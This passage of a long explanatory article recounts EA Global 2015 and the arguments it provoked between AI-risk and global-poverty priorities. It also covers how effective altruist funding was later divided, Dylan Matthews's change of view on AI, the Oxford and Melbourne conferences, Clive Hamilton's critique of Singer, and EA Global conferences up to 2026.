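The CEA staff rejected the "rounding error" remark. They wrote that dismissing the suffering of poor people was "not defensible", and that even someone who cared mainly about the distant future had reason to reduce poverty, because healthier people get more education and build stronger economies. They described those who prioritized AI as a minority. The movement's 2014 survey supports that description. Global poverty was the most popular cause, and MIRI came fourth among charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended.

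One forum commenter thought this picture misleading. The commenter wrote that global poverty "genuinely is increasingly marginalised and dismissed as an EA cause", and that organisations featured it prominently in their publicity partly to attract recruits whom they could later direct towards existential risk or building the movement. If so, a survey full of newcomers would show strong support for poverty work even as the leaders lost interest in it. The commenter, who favoured poverty charities and had not been able to attend the conference, declined to name the organisations, so the claim is hard to check.

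Kaufman shared Matthews's concern about the movement's spending on itself. Matthews wrote that "ultimately you have to stop being meta", or the movement would become good at expanding without necessarily helping anyone. Kaufman had told the conference that a movement could not grow for years and then suddenly switch to doing good, and he tried to divide his own efforts equally between growing the movement and doing good. CEA's staff conceded "some truth" in Matthews's related complaint that effective altruists were self-congratulatory.

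Kaufman thought AI risk advocates were wrong, but he did not want the movement to disown them. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he attributed the disagreement to real questions, such as whether it matters morally to bring more people into existence and how well anyone can work without feedback. He also doubted that AI safety was diverting much money from the poor. Most people who gave to AI safety would otherwise have spent the money on themselves, he argued, and those who switched from Oxfam to MIRI were far fewer than those who joined the movement and began giving much more to poverty charities. Kaufman gave no figures. His argument is plausible for individual donors, but less so for a foundation that has already decided to give its money away.

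### How the money was divided

The largest such foundation was moving towards AI that month. Staff of the Open Philanthropy Project wrote the review of AI risk that GiveWell published in August 2015. They did not know when human-level AI would arrive, how quickly it would improve after that, or whether it would pursue goals of its own, and they shared some of Matthews's doubts. But they had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing and found them largely unconvincing. They concluded that extreme uncertainty favoured preparation when a risk was plausible and the stakes were very large.

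One step in the staff's reasoning was weak because the January open letter could hardly have counted against their view. They saw a reason to worry if the scientists who signed it meant to endorse concern about losing control of AI, and also if the scientists had signed without thinking about it, since that meant experts were neglecting the problem.

The Open Philanthropy Project is now called Coefficient Giving. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that it moved about $1 billion in 2025, roughly 50 per cent of it to reducing catastrophic risks (which include pandemics as well as AI) and 35 per cent to global health. The movement as a whole is less focused on AI. It moved about $2 billion, around half of it to global health and 30 per cent (up from 20 per cent the year before) to catastrophic risks. GiveWell alone moved about $490 million, all to global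 health, compared with $28 million in 2014. Moore worked out these rough shares with help from an AI model.

Global health therefore has far more money than when Matthews wrote, although the biggest funder now spends more on catastrophic risks. It is less clear whether one cause has grown at the other's expense. *Historical EA funding data* appeared to show this in its first version, published in 2025, but its author stopped endorsing some of the findings after readers supplied missing figures. Attention has shifted more clearly, with 80,000 Hours turning further towards AI in 2025.

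Money from AI may eventually fund a good deal of global health work. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which one forum user put at about $37.8 billion. One of them, Dario Amodei, had promised 10 per cent of his income through Giving What We Can when he was a student. Moore cautioned that nobody knows how much of this money will arrive, or whether the donors will spend it according to effective altruist principles.

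### Matthews since 2015

Matthews stayed in the movement after the quarrel. From 2018 he was head writer of Future Perfect, a section of Vox about doing the most good, according to Mother Jones' *Dylan Matthews*. He wrote on the forum that he identified as an effective altruist, donated to GiveWell and had signed the Giving What We Can pledge. By 2022 he was describing effective altruism as a "multi-billion-dollar complex" that had grown more powerful and weirder, in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*. He left Vox in 2025 and joined Coefficient Giving that December, where he works on economic growth and abundance.

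In April 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" about AI. At the conference he had met several people who went on to do important work on AI, including Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of the company's AI, Claude. In 2015 he had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be responding to it. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, and that he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism. His employer is a major funder of AI safety, but anyone can see the speed of AI progress, which he says is the main thing he misjudged.

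Some forum users thought he had conceded too much. One argued that being right about how fast AI would improve does not show that safety research has made it less dangerous, and that companies would have done much of that research anyway because customers want reliable products. Others pointed to government AI safety institutes, independent testing organisations and techniques for finding hidden goals in a model. Most of these are signs of activity, and it is still hard to say how much they have reduced the risk, the same objection Kaufman raised in 2015.

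Matthews has not adopted all the views he once criticised. He is very sceptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He also does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon.

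## The Oxford and Melbourne conferences and the series that followed

Nearly all the argument over EA Global in 2015 was about the Mountain View conference. The Melbourne and Oxford conferences, which CEA held later the same month, attracted far less comment. CEA does not appear to have published an attendance figure for either, and the exact ticket price is also unclear.

### Oxford

The Oxford conference ran from 28 to 30 August, according to Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015), presumably in university buildings. Alterman named two headline speakers when announcing the programme in July. Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, had written *Predictably Irrational*, about the systematic mistakes people make in their decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found both the Future of Life Institute and a research centre on existential risk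 at Cambridge. Tallinn came from the existential risk side of the movement, but two speakers are too few to judge the balance of a three-day programme, and it is unclear what either of them argued there.

Kate Grant, the head of the Fistula Foundation, spoke about global health. The charity helps poor women in Africa and Asia who have an obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence. Grant credited the charity's effectiveness to its efficiency and transparency. The Life You Can Save, which Peter Singer founded, listed it among 16 recommended charities.

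Effective altruists use "effectiveness" to mean how much good a charity does with the money it gets. An efficient, transparent charity, with low overheads and published accounts, may still be working on a problem that is very expensive to fix. A donor would also want to know the price of each operation and how much it improves a woman's life.

### Melbourne

The Melbourne conference probably came before Oxford, since EA Global (2015) posted a summary of one of the Melbourne talks, *Non-human animal ethics*, on 28 August. The conference's exact dates and venue are unclear. One attendee, who knew nobody there beforehand, remembered it ten years later as small and simple, catered with carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. Many of the people in the conference photograph had since become the attendee's colleagues and close friends. Adam Ford's recordings are the best guide to what the speakers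 discussed.

Singer gave two talks. One was about how donors can be more effective and the different ways of having a larger impact. In the other, on animals, he first traced the history of moral progress towards equality among humans, then described what Judaism, Christianity and Aristotle taught about animals. He then discussed Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who held that a being deserves moral consideration if it can suffer or feel joy.

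If Bentham was right, a chicken's pain matters for the same reason a person's does, regardless of species or intelligence. A chicken still may not matter as much as a person, because animals may differ in how much they can suffer. Someone choosing between malaria nets and a campaign against battery cages would have to estimate that difference. The history of moral progress supports Singer's view less strongly than Bentham's principle does, because it shows that most people can be wrong about who matters, but not that they are wrong about animals.

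Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, began her 2015 talk *Repugnant Interventions* by promising "a bit of first-order theorizing about cause prioritization". The title presumably refers to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Suppose the best world is the one with the most total happiness. A world of 10 billion people with a happiness of 100 each has a total of 10^12. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a happiness of 1 each, is better because its total is 2 × 10^12.

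Most people find that very hard to accept, but it is difficult to avoid without accepting something that seems just as wrong. The puzzle matters in practice because many ways of doing good, such as preventing child deaths or paying for contraception, affect how many people will live. It also matters for Bostrom's argument about astronomical stakes, which relies on adding up future lives.

Greaves and Singer were also on a panel, *Philosophy and effective altruism*, with Justin Oakley and David Pearce. The discussion ranged from philosophy that people can use today to the "possible endpoints" of different ethical theories. Pearce is known for advocating an extreme endpoint, the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Oakley has defended virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do rather than which action has the best results. The panelists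 were therefore not all utilitarians, although critics often equate effective altruism with utilitarianism.

### Why Mountain View got the attention

Two days before the Oxford conference opened, a blogger at Earthbound Report complained in *Where is effective altruism going?* (2015) that almost everyone writing about the conferences was quoting Matthews's Vox article instead of the speakers. After going back to the sessions themselves, the blogger thought that people were reading too much into the panel with Elon Musk, since Melbourne had a whole session on parasitic worms.

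None of the Melbourne sessions described above was mainly about AI. They are only part of the programme, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the recollection of an Oxford attendee who cared very little about AI risk at the time. The attendee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Oxford had not caused the same complaints, even though the same team, with the same private opinions, had organised it in the same month. The attendee thought this was partly because effective altruists who care about AI tend to live in the San Francisco area, the largest centre of AI work, and that Musk's presence then shifted the Google programme further towards AI.

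One of the organisers gave a similar account. The team had scheduled nothing at the same time as Musk's panel because it expected that any other session would be empty, and even the panel's overflow room was standing room only. The team had also tried to get Bill Gates, but knew of nobody else in global poverty who was nearly as famous and whom it could reach. The organiser denied that the programme was an attempt to steer the movement towards AI.

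Another forum user thought the argument over balance was misplaced, because newcomers would notice a mismatch whatever was on the programme. The movement's introductory material was mostly about global poverty, while many of its leaders cared more about other causes. This explains the reaction of people like Matthews better than a count of sessions does. It also suggests that Oxford avoided complaints partly because of who attended.

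The blog Earthbound Report complained that no speakers from poor countries seemed to have been at the conference. The nearest it could find was Rajesh Mirchandani of the Center for Global Development, a former BBC journalist. It objected that donors were deciding which problems mattered before the people affected had any say. GiveDirectly partly addresses this by letting poor people decide how to spend the money, though somebody in a rich country still chooses who gets it.

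The blogger also feared that effective altruism might become "philanthropy without compassion", more interested in mathematics than in people.

### The 2016 conference in Melbourne and "The cold logic of doing good"

The charge of coldness came up again the next year at EAGxAustralia, a different conference in Melbourne. EAGx conferences are smaller versions of EA Global that local effective altruists organise. Betteridge (2016) reported in *Effective Altruism Australia conference* that Singer spoke at this one too and that other sessions covered Indigenous health and animal rights. Stephen Howes, director of the Development Policy Centre, spoke about foreign aid.

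*The cold logic of doing good*, by Clive Hamilton, a professor of public ethics, appeared in The Conversation just before the 2016 Melbourne conference opened. Its addendum is dated Friday 22 July, and 22 July fell on a Friday in 2016 but not in 2015. The article is easy to mistake for a response to the 2015 event because it begins by mentioning a conference in Melbourne "this weekend". A copy forwarded to a human-rights mailing list omits Hamilton's name, but the reprint *Peter Singer's cold logic of doing good through philanthropy* identifies him as the author.

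Hamilton admired Singer's own generosity but objected to an example from his 2013 TED talk, in which a donor could either provide a guide dog for one blind American or cure between 400 and 2,000 people of blindness in developing countries. Hamilton asked whether Singer would refuse a guide dog to his own blind son because people in Bangladesh deserved the money more.

Hamilton worried most about what society would be like if everyone reasoned this way. He thought that Singer's utilitarianism was also the basis of free-market economics, citing the economist Gary Becker, who analysed marriage as an exchange that helps two people produce "household commodities" such as meals, children and love. He suspected that for most people, living by the rules of effective altruism would be like being married to Becker.

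The guide dog is a weak example because Singer was comparing two gifts to strangers, and someone can accept that comparison and still put their own child first. Hamilton had anticipated this objection, and thought it would be irrational to use such calculations only for charity. That may be true of a strict utilitarian, but Giving What We Can asked its members for 10 per cent of their income and let them spend the rest as they liked. The comparison with free markets also overlooks that markets respond most to people with money, while Singer wants to direct money to people who have almost none.

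Hamilton made a better argument in the addendum, after readers responded. One of them, Dean Taylor, pointed out that Singer often admits to hypocrisy and says that his conclusions clash with his feelings. Hamilton replied that calling the clash hypocrisy avoided the question of whether the reasoning was wrong. He accepted that philosophers can sometimes show a gut feeling to be indefensible, but accused effective altruists of using reason as a bulldozer.

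Scott Alexander faced the same difficulty over AI risk in 2015, when he defended strange calculations but did not fully follow them in his own giving. Nobody has a general rule for deciding whether to distrust the calculation or the feeling.

### Berkeley and the lessons of 2015

EA Global moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 and ran from 5 to 7 August. It received 2,152 applications for about 1,000 places and had around 80 speakers. Labenz said several of the changes came from experience with the earlier conferences. Attendees had complained that those focused too much on specific causes, so the team made intellectual modesty and scepticism about its own views one of the conference's goals. It did not prioritise famous speakers, because the publicity around Musk had given outsiders the wrong impression. It also spent more time on signs, room layouts and catering estimates.

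The team tried harder to find speakers from under-represented groups and made sure no panel was all male. Labenz thought this was a significant improvement on 2015 but was still not satisfied. After the quarrel over meat at Mountain View, the organisers chose to serve only vegetarian and vegan food and put a restaurant guide in the programme for attendees who wanted something else.

AI was still on the programme. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gave a talk on common myths about advanced AI, according to the institute's August 2016 newsletter. EA Global's schedule also listed a panel on the end of poverty, which Singer opened remotely, and sessions on policy, the risks of biological research and the replication crisis (the discovery that other researchers could not reproduce many published scientific findings).

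Labenz's team surveyed attendees a week later to measure the conference's effects. Of the about 90 people who replied, 14 per cent said they had significantly changed their life plans because of the conference, and 5 per cent said it had led them to take the Giving What We Can pledge. Labenz warned that people influenced by the conference were probably more likely to reply. The pledge figures support this, since only 23 attendees, about 2 per cent of the total, signed at the conference or in the following weeks.

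### EA Global in 2025 and 2026

By August 2025 CEA had run 24 EA Global conferences. The largest, in London that June, had 1,596 attendees, 12 per cent more than the year before, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* by RobertHarling (2025), who runs the programme. It cost CEA about $850 per attendee after income, the best result in several years. Berkeley had cost only about $20 per attendee after ticket sales and sponsorship, but that figure excludes staff time and travel, so the two are not strictly comparable.

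New York had its first EA Global in October 2025. The 2026 conferences were in San Francisco in February, London in May and New York again in October. Oxford and Australia now have EAGx conferences instead. *Upcoming conferences* lists both among six EAGx events between August and November 2026, along with Berkeley, Berlin, Singapore and India. CEA's calendar for the same months also includes smaller events called EA Summits, in cities such as Lusaka, Santiago and Istanbul. The locations, at least, partly address the complaint that the movement had too little contact with poorer countries.

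CEA does not seem to publish what share of sessions are about AI. At the 2025 London conference, more than 400 people came to the closing session, where William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed effective altruism's relationship to AI safety. The programme also had a panel on insect farming and a talk on early results from a model of digital consciousness.

Personal impressions are not a reliable guide to what a whole conference focused on. After a recent London conference, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who writes about animal suffering, wrote *The Unparalleled Awesomeness of Effective Altruism Conferences*, which is mostly about people who work on shrimp, chickens and insects. Matthews had left Mountain View with the impression that existential risk dominated everything. Both conferences were large and let people choose whom to talk to, and neither writer could have met more than a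 small part of the crowd.

Zachary Robinson, who now runs CEA, acknowledges that AI safety gets more emphasis than any other cause. But he said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and pointed out that global health still receives much more money. The New York conference that October took place amid attacks from the Trump administration, including a memo in which the White House accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Robinson hopes to use the new attention to explain effective altruism better, because "people are curious to learn about us now".
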